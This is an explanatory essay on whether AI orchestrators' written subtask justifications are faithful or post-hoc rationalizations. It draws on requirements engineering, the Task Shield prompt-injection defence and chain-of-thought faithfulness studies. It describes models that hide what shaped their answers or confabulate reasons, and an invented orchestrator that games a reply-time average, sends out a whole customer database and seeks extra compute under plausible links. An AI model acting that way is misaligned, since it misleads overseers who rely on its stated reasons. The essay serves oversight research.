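# AI-written subtask justifications as possible post-hoc rationalizations

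## What a subtask justification is and what it is meant to show

A subtask justification is a written statement of how one piece of work serves a larger goal. In AI systems that do their own planning, a person sets a top-level objective, and an AI model called the orchestrator divides it into subtasks and assigns them to other agents or tools. (An agent here is a language model that calls tools, such as a search engine or a database, and reads the results.) The system's designer can require the orchestrator to record which objective each subtask serves. This recorded claim, along with any written reason for it, is called the link. The requirement may restrain what the orchestrator does, or it may only lead the orchestrator to attach a plausible explanation to what it would have done anyway.

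### How an orchestrator splits an objective

*AOrchestra* (2026), a design for systems of this kind, gives the orchestrator three kinds of action: acting on its environment directly, for instance by running a command or editing code; handing a subtask to a sub-agent, much as it would call any other tool; and declaring the task finished. To hand over a subtask, the orchestrator has to give an instruction, but the instruction works without a reason.

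Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working system in which a lead agent reads the user's question, chooses a strategy, saves its plan to memory and creates sub-agents that search in parallel. When their findings come back, it decides whether to create more. Anthropic's engineers found that each sub-agent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers' requirements cover what the sub-agent should do, so an instruction could meet all of them and still leave out what the subtask contributes to the user's question.

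That gap matters more as work moves away from the person who asked for it. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that uses agents to turn a body of mathematics into machine-checkable proofs, a sub-agent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation. It works only from the instructions, notes and files it is given, so it receives no purpose that the orchestrator didn't write down. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation passes on authority and responsibility as well as dividing a task into pieces. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. When agents pass work along a chain, a wide zone lets a small mismatch with the original intent travel all the way down. A written link at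 each step is one possible remedy, since it gives every agent something to compare its instructions with.

### What the rule requires

Some products already have a rule of this kind. One is Paperclip, software for running a company whose employees are all AI agents. A human sets the goal, a "CEO" agent proposes a strategy, and once the human approves it, the CEO agent creates and assigns tasks. The specification for the first release (Paperclip, 2026) requires every task to trace to the company's goals. A task satisfies the rule if its database entry links to a goal directly, through a parent task, or through a project attached to a goal. According to Paperclip's *Goals* documentation page, tasks inherit their goals from the project that contains them, so moving a task to another project changes the goal it counts towards without anyone writing anything. Paperclip's *Delegation* describes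 the hierarchy as a way to "always see why work is happening". That seems overstated, because the hierarchy shows which goal a task sits under but not how the task is supposed to help.

A stricter rule demands the missing sentence as well. For each subtask, the orchestrator must state how doing it advances the objective.

Both versions resemble requirements traceability, an established engineering practice. Engineers building a large system work out detailed requirements from high-level ones and keep a table linking each detailed item to the higher-level item behind it (its parent), so that readers can follow the link in either direction. NASA's *SWE-052*, the agency's software traceability rule, extends the table to design, code, tests and hazards, partly to ensure that "only what is required is developed". If an item has no parent, it is called an orphan, and the project team and assurance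 staff discuss whether the project needs it. If it does, they add the missing parent. Some items have no direct parent for good reasons. For example, building the software as several components creates a need for interfaces between them, even though the system requirements don't include any. These items are called derived requirements, and NASA wants a separate justification showing that each serves a purpose. NASA therefore requires only a link to the parent for most items and a written reason for the exceptions, whereas the stricter rule for orchestrators requires a written reason for every subtask.

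The practice has begun to spread to AI tools. Kiro, an AI coding tool, writes requirements in a fixed form whose stated benefits include traceability through to implementation. But a review of 355 papers on building agents, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026), found that requirements accounted for the smallest share of contributions among five stages of development.

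### An invented example

In an invented example, a company takes 20 hours on average to reply to a customer support ticket. Its managers give an orchestrator the objective of cutting that to 8 hours without lowering customer satisfaction. The orchestrator proposes four subtasks and writes a justification linking each one to the objective.

| Subtask | Link |
|---|---|
| (a) Route tickets by topic | Routing each ticket by topic sends it straight to someone who can answer it, which removes the hours tickets now lose in transfers between teams. |
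| (b) Automatically close tickets silent for a day | Closing inactive tickets clears the queue, so that staff can reach the customers who still need help sooner. |
| (c) Copy the whole customer database to an outside analytics service | Analysing full customer histories will reveal which kinds of request cause the longest delays, so that the team can fix those first. |
| (d) Request a larger compute budget | More computing capacity will allow the system to sort tickets and draft replies in parallel, shortening the wait for every customer. |

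All four sentences read well, and a busy manager could approve them in under a minute, but the subtasks differ greatly in quality.

Subtask (a) probably helps, provided that misdirected tickets really do cause part of the delay. Subtask (b) depends on whose silence it is. If a customer has gone quiet after getting an answer, closing the ticket does little harm. But at a company that takes 20 hours on average, some tickets will have been silent for a day because the company has not replied. Suppose that of every 100 tickets, 75 get a reply after 8 hours and 25 get one after 56 hours. The average is then

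(75 × 8 + 25 × 56) / 100 = 20 hours.

Suppose the company now closes every ticket that has been silent for 24 hours. The 25 slow tickets never get a reply, and if the company averages only over tickets it has answered, they no longer count. The average falls to exactly 8 hours, even though no customer got a faster answer and a quarter got none.

The analysis in (c) might be worth doing, but it needs only the times and topics of tickets. Sending an outside firm the whole customer database would expose every customer's personal details without improving reply times any further. The extra capacity in (d) helps if computing is delaying replies, but it changes very little if tickets are waiting for someone to answer them. The link contains no figure that would show which is the case.

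### Four properties of a link

Calling a subtask "justified" can mean any of four things. The weakest is that the record links the subtask to an objective, which software can verify by itself.

A link is plausible if it convinces the people who read it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility this way for explanations of what a language-processing model has done. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is accurate.

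A link is substantive if the subtask serves the objective, whatever caused the orchestrator to choose it. Whether it serves the objective is a fact about the support desk, so the company could find out by routing tickets by topic for a month and measuring the result, without knowing anything about the orchestrator.

A link is faithful if the stated reason reflects what actually produced the choice. Faithfulness is much harder to establish. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human readers cannot judge it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that measuring faithfulness remains an open problem because these tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also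 want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. A one-sentence link presumably simplifies it a great deal.

Of the four, "substantive" and "faithful" are the easiest to mix up. Philosophers make a similar distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, and motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*). For AI models, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer.

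A justification can be true but unfaithful, or faithful but false. Suppose the orchestrator proposed (a) because nearly every support project in its training data involved routing by topic, and wrote the sentence about transfers between teams afterwards. That sentence is a post-hoc rationalization, a reason written to support a choice already made on other grounds. It is unfaithful, but it may still be true, in which case the tickets will move faster.

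*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) makes a related argument about people. An infant crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has invented a reason that played no part in the action, but the reason is correct because natural selection shaped the instinct around a real danger. Cushman accepts that if actions came only from sound reasoning or outright error, inventing reasons afterwards would just spread the errors into later beliefs. An invented reason is therefore useful only to the extent that the habit behind the choice was good, and a habit learned from other companies' support desks may not suit this one.

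The opposite case is a faithful justification for a bad subtask. Suppose the orchestrator proposed (b) because it had worked out that closing old tickets would lower the average, and wrote exactly that. The justification would be faithful, but a quarter of the customers would still go without an answer. It would also be less plausible than the version in the table, which leaves out the average. A manager would be more likely to reject (b) after reading the honest version.

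Reading the orchestrator's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action, does not settle such cases by itself. The chain of thought does at least come before the action, whereas a link may be written afterward. But the same model generates both, and experiments are needed to test whether the chain of thought is faithful.

### Three ways the rule could work

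Writing a justification can change which subtasks the orchestrator chooses. While trying to write a link for (c), it might notice that ticket times and topics would be enough, and replace the copy of the database with a small export. This can happen only if the orchestrator writes the reason while the choice is still open and the writing influences that choice.

The rule could also let a checker, human or AI, reject some subtasks. Paperclip has a similar gate for whole strategies. The CEO agent may draft tasks but not start them until the human approves the first strategy. A sub-agent could in principle check the link on its own task, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that it may be reluctant to challenge a request because models tend to please and follow instructions.

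An explanation can help with checking even if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its output, yet they help people make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany correct outputs. Justifications would help someone checking links in the same way if bad subtasks tended to come with worse sentences, but in the table above they do not.

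Tomašev and colleagues apply their own check to a subtask's result rather than to the reason given for it. Under what they call "contract-first decomposition", an orchestrator may delegate a subtask only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise must keep splitting it.

Finally, the rule could leave a useful record. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents were missing obvious information, the engineers could not see why until they added full tracing of what the agents did. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an orchestrator for mining operations that cites the sub-agent calls behind every answer and presents the result as an "auditable decision record". Traces like these show what the system did, and links would add what each step was for. If the company later dropped its reply-time target, substantive links would be enough for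 its managers to look up which subtasks had lost their purpose, but an investigator asking why the company's orchestrator copied the customer database would need a faithful link.

The rival hypothesis is that the rule does none of this. The orchestrator picks the subtasks it would have picked anyway and writes a plausible sentence for each, the checker approves them all, and the recorded sentences explain nothing. This can be tested, at least in principle. If the hypothesis is right, an orchestrator will propose subtasks like (c) as often with the rule as without it, checkers will accept links for useless subtasks about as often as for useful ones, and people investigating a failure will do no better with the links than without them.

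An empty rule would also do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The support managers are in a similar position. They would probably have questioned a bare request to copy the customer database to an outside firm, but they may not question the same request when it comes with a convincing justification.

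## Why almost any subtask can be linked to a broad objective

Each link in the support-desk table is a claim that a subtask helps to cut reply times. An orchestrator can truthfully make that claim about a great many subtasks. A subtask can help even if its effect is small, it uses a lot of resources, it contributes only through a long chain of steps, or a more efficient subtask would have done the same job. How much a link restricts the orchestrator depends on the relation it must establish, which in existing methods ranges from "helps" to mathematical proof.

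### When helping is enough

The weak relation works well in computer security. An agent that reads web pages and emails is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material and the agent follows them. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that checks whether an instruction serves the user's goals, rather than whether it is harmful. The paper defines an instruction as contributing to a user instruction if it "helps achieve" that instruction's goal, given the conversation so far, and as aligned if it contributes to at least one of the user's instructions.

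To apply this definition, a language model extracts the instructions from each message and scores each one from 0 to 1 against every user instruction. If the user wants to book a meeting room, looking up which rooms are free scores high, even though it books nothing. If the user wants to share the project budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score because it is a reasonable attempt that might fail. Task Shield adds up the scores and flags the instruction only if the total is 0, though designers can set a slightly higher threshold. It blocks flagged tool calls and reminds the agent what the user asked for.

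Jia and colleagues tested the defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated travel, office, banking and messaging tasks. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, under the strongest of three attacks.

| | No defence | Task Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 47.69% | 2.07% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 50.08% | 69.79% |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 69.07% | 73.20% |

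Each task ran once, so the small gain in the last row may be chance, but the fall in successful attacks is far too large for chance to explain.

This low threshold works here because the attacker's instruction usually has nothing to do with the user's request. In one example, a user wants the preparation steps for a single dish, but the menu's footer contains a command to give instructions and costs for every dish. Listing the other dishes doesn't help with the user's request, so it should score 0.

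An orchestrator's subtasks are different because the orchestrator writes them with the objective in view, so even the bad ones have some connection to it. In the support-desk example, closing silent tickets (b) lowers the measured average, analysing customer histories (c) might reveal a cause of delay, and extra computing capacity (d) might speed up the drafting of replies. All three help under the definition, so they should pass.

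Jia and colleagues' instructions for the scoring model are somewhat stricter than their definition. The model must give 0 to intermediate steps that it cannot justify as necessary and to tool calls whose details don't fit the request. A model that applies these rules carefully might therefore stop (c), which sends out far more data than the analysis needs. But the sample answer in the same instructions gives 0.5 to an instruction it describes as "unnecessary or unrelated", and a score of 0.5 passes.

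The scoring also can't register harm, because no score can fall below 0. Suppose (b) scores 0.8 on faster replies and 0 on customer satisfaction. The total is 0.8, which passes, whether closing the tickets left satisfaction unchanged or ruined it.

A subtask can also appear to help only because someone has the facts wrong. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a coding agent choosing between two software packages in a public catalogue. The publisher of one falsely claims that it is the maintained successor to the other, whose development has stopped. The agent believes the claim and installs that package. The false claim worked in all 72 pairs in one undefended test, and in about half of the decisions made by 13 further agents. Louck and colleagues argue that Task Shield would not catch it, because the claim contains no instruction to score and the user asked the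 agent to install a package. Subtask (d) has the same weakness, because a check for helpfulness doesn't establish whether computing is what delays replies.

### Proving that the plan is enough

Requirements engineers have a stronger relation, which forces them to write such facts down. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), using three kinds of statement that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines for students. A requirement, R, describes the world as the customer would like it to be. Domain knowledge, K, describes the world as it is regardless of the new system. A specification, S, describes what the system will do, in terms that engineers can implement directly. The work is finished, in the version quoted by Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, when there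 is a proof that

K, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from K and S together. K and S must also be consistent, because in classical logic a contradiction proves anything.

For the support desk, R is the managers' objective, S is the list of subtasks and K is a set of facts about the company. Suppose that transfers between teams account for 5 of the 20 hours. Routing tickets by topic (a) can then reduce the average to 15 hours at best, so it does not entail the objective by itself. The plan's other subtasks would have to save at least 7 more hours. The link in the table mentions "the hours tickets now lose in transfers" but not how many. To complete the proof, the orchestrator would have to state the figure of 5 hours, which the managers could check against their records.

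Whether (b) passes depends on how the managers word the requirement. If they ask only for an average of 8 hours over answered tickets, closing the silent tickets achieves it, as the arithmetic in the previous section proves. If they also ask that every customer get a reply, the proof fails. In her own summary of the 1997 paper, Zave stresses that requirements are entirely about the environment, which here means customers waiting for answers rather than the status of tickets in a database. She and Jackson also wanted the customer to confirm that R expresses everything they want from the project, which logic alone can't establish.

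Requiring the subtasks to entail the objective also fails to exclude unnecessary ones. Suppose that (a) and two other subtasks are enough to prove the objective. If the orchestrator adds (c), the proof still works, because an extra premise never invalidates a proof in classical logic. A sound plan could therefore include copying the customer database.

Axel van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, closes most of this gap. In his method, engineers break a goal G into subgoals G₁ to Gₙ, using known properties of the domain, Dom. The breakdown is correct if it meets three conditions:

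- Completeness: {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G. The subgoals and the domain properties guarantee the goal.
- Consistency: {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊭ false. They do not contradict one another.
- Minimality: for every i, the set without Gᵢ no longer guarantees G. The goal needs each subgoal.

The completeness test can expose a missing step. In one of van Lamsweerde's examples, a train has to move to the next section of track. The plan starts with two subgoals, that the signal eventually turns to "go" and that the train advances when it does. A software tool that searches for counterexamples showed that these were not enough, because the train could roll back to the previous section while the signal was still at "stop". The plan needed a third subgoal, that the train wait where it is.

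For the orchestrator, minimality matters more. If the plan still reaches 8 hours without (c), then (c) doesn't belong in it, however convincing its link to the objective sounds. The same is true of (d), unless evidence shows that tickets spend hours waiting for computing. But the minimality test can remove only whole subtasks. If the plan needs the analysis and only (c) supplies the data, the test keeps the entire database copy, because the plan contains no smaller export to compare it with.

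### Where proof is too strict

Few plans for open-ended work could pass these tests. A support team investigates delays because it doesn't yet know what causes them, so an orchestrator couldn't prove in advance that the investigation will shorten them. Similarly, any search that Anthropic's research agents run may find nothing. Task Shield gives a reasonable attempt a medium score, which suits this kind of work better than requiring proof.

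Many objectives are also matters of degree or chance. In *Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde calls a goal "soft" if nobody can clearly establish that a system has met it. Engineers use soft goals to choose between options. Customer satisfaction is probably a soft goal, unless managers agree to measure it by a survey score. Most business targets require something to happen in at least a given percentage of cases, and van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* notes that engineers have little support for handling such requirements.

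Jureta objects that entailment cannot identify the best plan. If three specifications all satisfy the requirement, they are equally good under Zave and Jackson's condition. Showing that one is best requires comparing it with at least one other. Examining (c) alone, however rigorously, would therefore not show that a smaller export would be enough.

A valid proof also doesn't guarantee a good result, because one of its assumptions may be false. Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver wants to set off. On a hot day, the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the car releases its brake when it shouldn't, even though the reasoning from assumption to requirement is correct.

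A practical rule for orchestrators would probably require more than a claim that the subtask helps, but less than proof. The orchestrator could be required to give an estimate of the effect, the fact behind the estimate, and what the plan would lose without the subtask. For (a), it might then write that transfers take up 5 of the 20 hours, that routing should save about 4 of them, and that the rest of the plan would get only to 12 without routing. This is well short of proof, but if it is wrong, the company could find out within a month.

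### What makes linking easier

Vague objectives make almost everything relevant. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list. The list includes paying an electricity bill and buying groceries, and both count as aligned once the agent has read the list. This seems to mean that anyone who can add an item to the list can add to the user's objective. An aim such as "improve customer support" is nearly as open, since it would cover all four subtasks in the table as well as a new website, a staff training course and a chatbot.

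Van Lamsweerde's method has a partial safeguard against this. Engineers find higher-level goals by asking why they want the lower-level ones, and they stop when they reach a goal that the people, devices and software in the system could not achieve by themselves. Agent builders may not have an equivalent. Ge and colleagues found that guidance from Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, starts from a use case and doesn't specify how to turn a task goal into a set of requirements.

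Having many objectives has much the same effect as having a vague one, because a subtask needs to help with only one of them. Suppose that a useless subtask has a 10% chance of scoring above 0 against any single instruction. Against ten instructions, if the chances are independent, it passes with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Allowing long causal chains makes it possible to link even more subtasks to an objective. For (c) to shorten replies, the outside service has to produce a usable analysis, the analysis has to identify a cause of delay, the team has to be able to fix that cause, and the fix has to lower the average. If each step has a 70% chance of working once the previous one has, the whole chain works about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The sentence in the table treats each step as certain. Task Shield deliberately counts intermediate steps, which is necessary because an agent has to find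 a free room before booking it, but its rule doesn't limit how many steps may lie between an action and the goal.

A subtask may not help an objective even if it helps with something that usually does. Closing silent tickets shortens the queue, and a shorter queue usually means faster replies. Both claims are reasonable, but the conclusion that closing silent tickets speeds up replies is false, because it shortens the queue only by dropping customers who were still waiting.

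Some resources are useful for nearly any goal, including money, computing capacity, data and access permissions. In its link for (d), the orchestrator writes that more capacity will let the system "sort tickets and draft replies in parallel". The sentence would work equally well for a translation agency if "contracts" replaced "tickets" and "translations" replaced "replies". A reason that fits almost every objective gives a manager very little evidence that the subtask serves this one. Requests for such resources also deserve more care than most, because a larger budget or a wider permission may outlast the subtask that justified it. Many projects do need more computing capacity, but to show that this one does, the orchestrator would have to cite something specific to the support desk, such as how long tickets wait for software within the 20 hours.

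### Measuring how well a check separates good from bad

A check is useful if it accepts good subtasks more often than bad ones. Its discrimination, D, is the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

D = (share of good subtasks accepted) / (share of bad subtasks accepted).

Here a good subtask is one that serves the objective. If D is 1, acceptance carries no information.

If 100 of 1,000 subtasks are bad, a lenient check that accepts 98% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones lets through 882 good subtasks and 90 bad ones. Bad subtasks then make up 9.3% of the 972 accepted, compared with 10% before the check. A stricter check that accepts the same 98% of good subtasks but only 20% of bad ones lets through 882 good and 20 bad, which lowers the bad share to 2.2%.

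| Good accepted | Bad accepted | Discrimination | Bad share of accepted subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 9.3% |
| 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 2.2% |

A form of Bayes' rule gives the same results. The odds that an accepted subtask is good equal the odds before the check multiplied by D. The odds of good to bad start at 9 to 1. The lenient check raises them to 9.8 to 1, and the stricter one to 44.1 to 1.

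Of the 28 subtasks the reviewer turned down under the lenient check, 18 were good. The check could still easily look like a working control to a manager, because every subtask has a written reason and someone has reviewed each one and rejected some.

The ratio doesn't measure how much useful work a check rejects. A check that accepts 49% of good subtasks and 10% of bad ones also has a discrimination of 4.9, but it rejects more than half of the good ones. The share of bad subtasks among those accepted also depends on the share among those proposed. If half of an orchestrator's proposals were bad, 17% of the subtasks accepted by a check with a discrimination of 4.9 would still be bad.

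Discrimination also depends on the kind of bad subtask being checked. Task Shield cut successful attacks on GPT-4o by a factor of 23. This suggests that a test of helpfulness separates irrelevant instructions from relevant ones very well, although the figure isn't an acceptance rate, since an agent may ignore an injected instruction without any help. The same test could have a discrimination close to 1 for subtasks like (b), (c) and (d), which are relevant but unwise. A company would therefore need to measure the test's discrimination on subtasks of this kind whose value it already knows.

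### How intent fades over several levels

The calculation so far covers one step from objective to subtask. Large jobs have more, because sub-agents may split their own tasks and pass the pieces on. In the support-desk example, this could happen:

1. To cut reply times, shorten the queue.
2. To shorten the queue, remove tickets that need no more work.
3. To find those tickets, look for ones that have been silent for a day.
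4. To remove them, write a script that closes silent tickets.
5. To keep the queue short, run the script every night.

Each step helps with the one above it, and an agent could write a sensible link for all five. The result is subtask (b). The chain goes wrong at step 3, where silence starts to count as a finished ticket. The agent that writes the script may never have seen the objective and has no reason to object.

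If each level preserves the original intent with probability 0.9, and the levels are independent, the probability that the intent survives all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

To keep the overall figure at 0.9, each level would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

The 59% figure rests on the strong assumption that levels fail independently. The intent survives more often than that if the levels tend to fail together, for instance because the same model misreads the same phrase each time, or if an agent lower down corrects an earlier mistake. But agents further down usually see less of the original request, so the chance that each one preserves the intent may drop below 0.9 as the chain gets longer.

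Proof is more reliable across many levels. If the subtasks entail a requirement and the requirement entails the objective, then the subtasks entail the objective. Van Lamsweerde links proofs this way, from technical specifications up to high-level goals, and calls each one a satisfaction argument. But each level adds its own assumptions. If the assumptions at each of five levels hold with probability 0.9, again independently, the chance that all of them hold is only 59%. Still, the engineers have listed the assumptions, so they can check the doubtful ones.

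With ordinary links, a checker could compare each subtask with the top-level objective as well as with its parent. At step 3, the checker would ask whether closing tickets after a day's silence gets customers their answers sooner. But the managers' objective mentions only reply times and satisfaction. The checker would have firmer grounds to reject the script if the managers had also written that every customer must get a reply.

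## How a reason can be written after the choice is made

If the orchestrator had already decided to route tickets by topic (a) when it wrote the link about transfers, the link did not influence its choice, even if the link is true. Researchers have studied this pattern mostly in models that answer questions, where they can compare the answer a model gives after writing out its reasoning with the answer it would have given without that reasoning.

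### How the answer can come first

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes all the text so far through a stack of layers, which turn the text into long lists of numbers called activations. It then uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The model has processed the whole question before it writes the first word of its reasoning. If the question is easy, this may be enough to determine the answer, and the model then writes its reasoning from activations that already favour that answer. It has learned from human writing in which arguments lead to the conclusions they support, so premises that fit the favoured answer become more likely than premises that don't. The text reads as a derivation because its steps come in a sensible order and end at the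 answer. Training does little to prevent this. As Liu, Williams-King and colleagues point out in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), it rewards a correct final answer whether or not that answer depends on the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside a model. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by ordinary addition and partly with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying. In the other, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, because that value would lead to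 the hinted answer.

The order of a subtask and its justification in an orchestrator's plan matters because each token can depend only on the text before it. If the subtask comes first, the written justification can't have influenced it, although it may influence later subtasks. Putting the justification first makes influence possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the orchestrator may already be likely to choose a particular subtask before it writes either.

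A reason written after the choice can still be faithful. The hours lost in transfers may have influenced the activations that produced (a), in which case the sentence gives the real reason after the fact, as people's explanations often do. The order of writing shows only whether the sentence could have affected the choice.

### Early experiments

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with the correct option always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it pointed to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

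In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short, reworded or inserted mistakes into the written reasoning of Claude models, then checked whether the models' answers changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task, so the results don't support one conclusion about a model as a whole.

Both experiments planted patterns or errors, and a model might behave better without them. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) therefore used pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models had a systematic bias towards "yes" or "no", so they gave the same answer to both questions and wrote a justification each time. The researchers also found models correcting arithmetic errors without saying so. In one illustration, a model works out that the long side of a triangle is 16 when it should be 13, then a few lines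 later adds up the sides using 13, so its written steps don't lead to its total.

### Decoding the answer in advance

These experiments infer an early decision from behaviour, but Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it in the models' activations. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a historical statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social interaction is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

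For each question, they recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely each question's activations pointed along w. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models.

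| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social situations | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On tasks where reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, the final answer can be predicted almost perfectly before the model writes anything. It is hardest to predict on logical deduction, where reasoning helps most. The other four models follow the same pattern, with AUCs of only 0.69 to 0.78 on deduction.

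However, being able to read a model's leaning doesn't show that its decision is fixed. Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots and checked whether the answer changed. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, it changed at most 20% of the time. The main exception was Gemma 2 9B on sport, which changed its answer 52% of the time even though the AUC was 0.956. The dots may have confused it, since it did much better when the researchers asked for a bare answer. Still, this result is a reason not to treat a high AUC as proof that the reasoning did nothing.

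Even when a model settles on an answer early, the reasoning it reads can still change that answer. When the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though reasoning was least useful on that task.

To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the activations while the model was writing. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same length. It also changed the reasons the model wrote. When they pushed a model towards "yes" on a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player, a false premise that made the wrong answer look sensible, which they call confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

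An orchestrator's links could fail in the same two ways. "Tickets wait for hours because the software is short of computing capacity" would be a confabulation if staff shortages were the real cause. A manager who reads carefully can catch a reason that doesn't entail its conclusion, but catching a false premise requires some knowledge of the support desk.

Part of the steering effect may have bypassed the reasoning, because the researchers steered the model at every token, including those that state the final answer. They also tried the method on one reasoning model, which was trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. They had some success predicting its answers but little success changing them. Cox and colleagues still expect such models to rationalize sometimes, because working out an answer afresh wastes computation if the model is already confident of it.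 This argument about incentives is plausible but has little experimental support so far.

### What models leave out

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also tested whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and kept the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

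In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates of 25% and 39% are therefore not typical of reasoning models in general. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint, and was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to agreeing with the user (53.9%).

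Young also compared how often models mentioned the hint in the thinking they wrote before answering and in the answers themselves. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the thinking but only about 28.6% of the answers. The search is crude and counts a passing mention as an admission, but the gap still matters here because a link is more like an answer than like thinking. It is a short statement for a reader, and the orchestrator usually writes it after thinking.

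Suppose a supplier's brochure in the company's files recommends an outside analytics service, and this recommendation led the orchestrator to propose copying the customer database (c). The orchestrator's thinking might well mention the brochure, but the link in the support-desk table mentions only the causes of delay.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in 2026 for a serious objection to hint tests, which is that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. If a hint leads a model to examine option C first, and it then finds a good argument for C, the model may choose C because of that argument. Exame reports in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. The measured rates also depend on how cases are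 classified. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Hint tests do establish that explanations are often incomplete, and the omissions may not be random. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time on a set of logic puzzles, but helpful hints less than 2% of the time.

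### How training can separate reasons from answers

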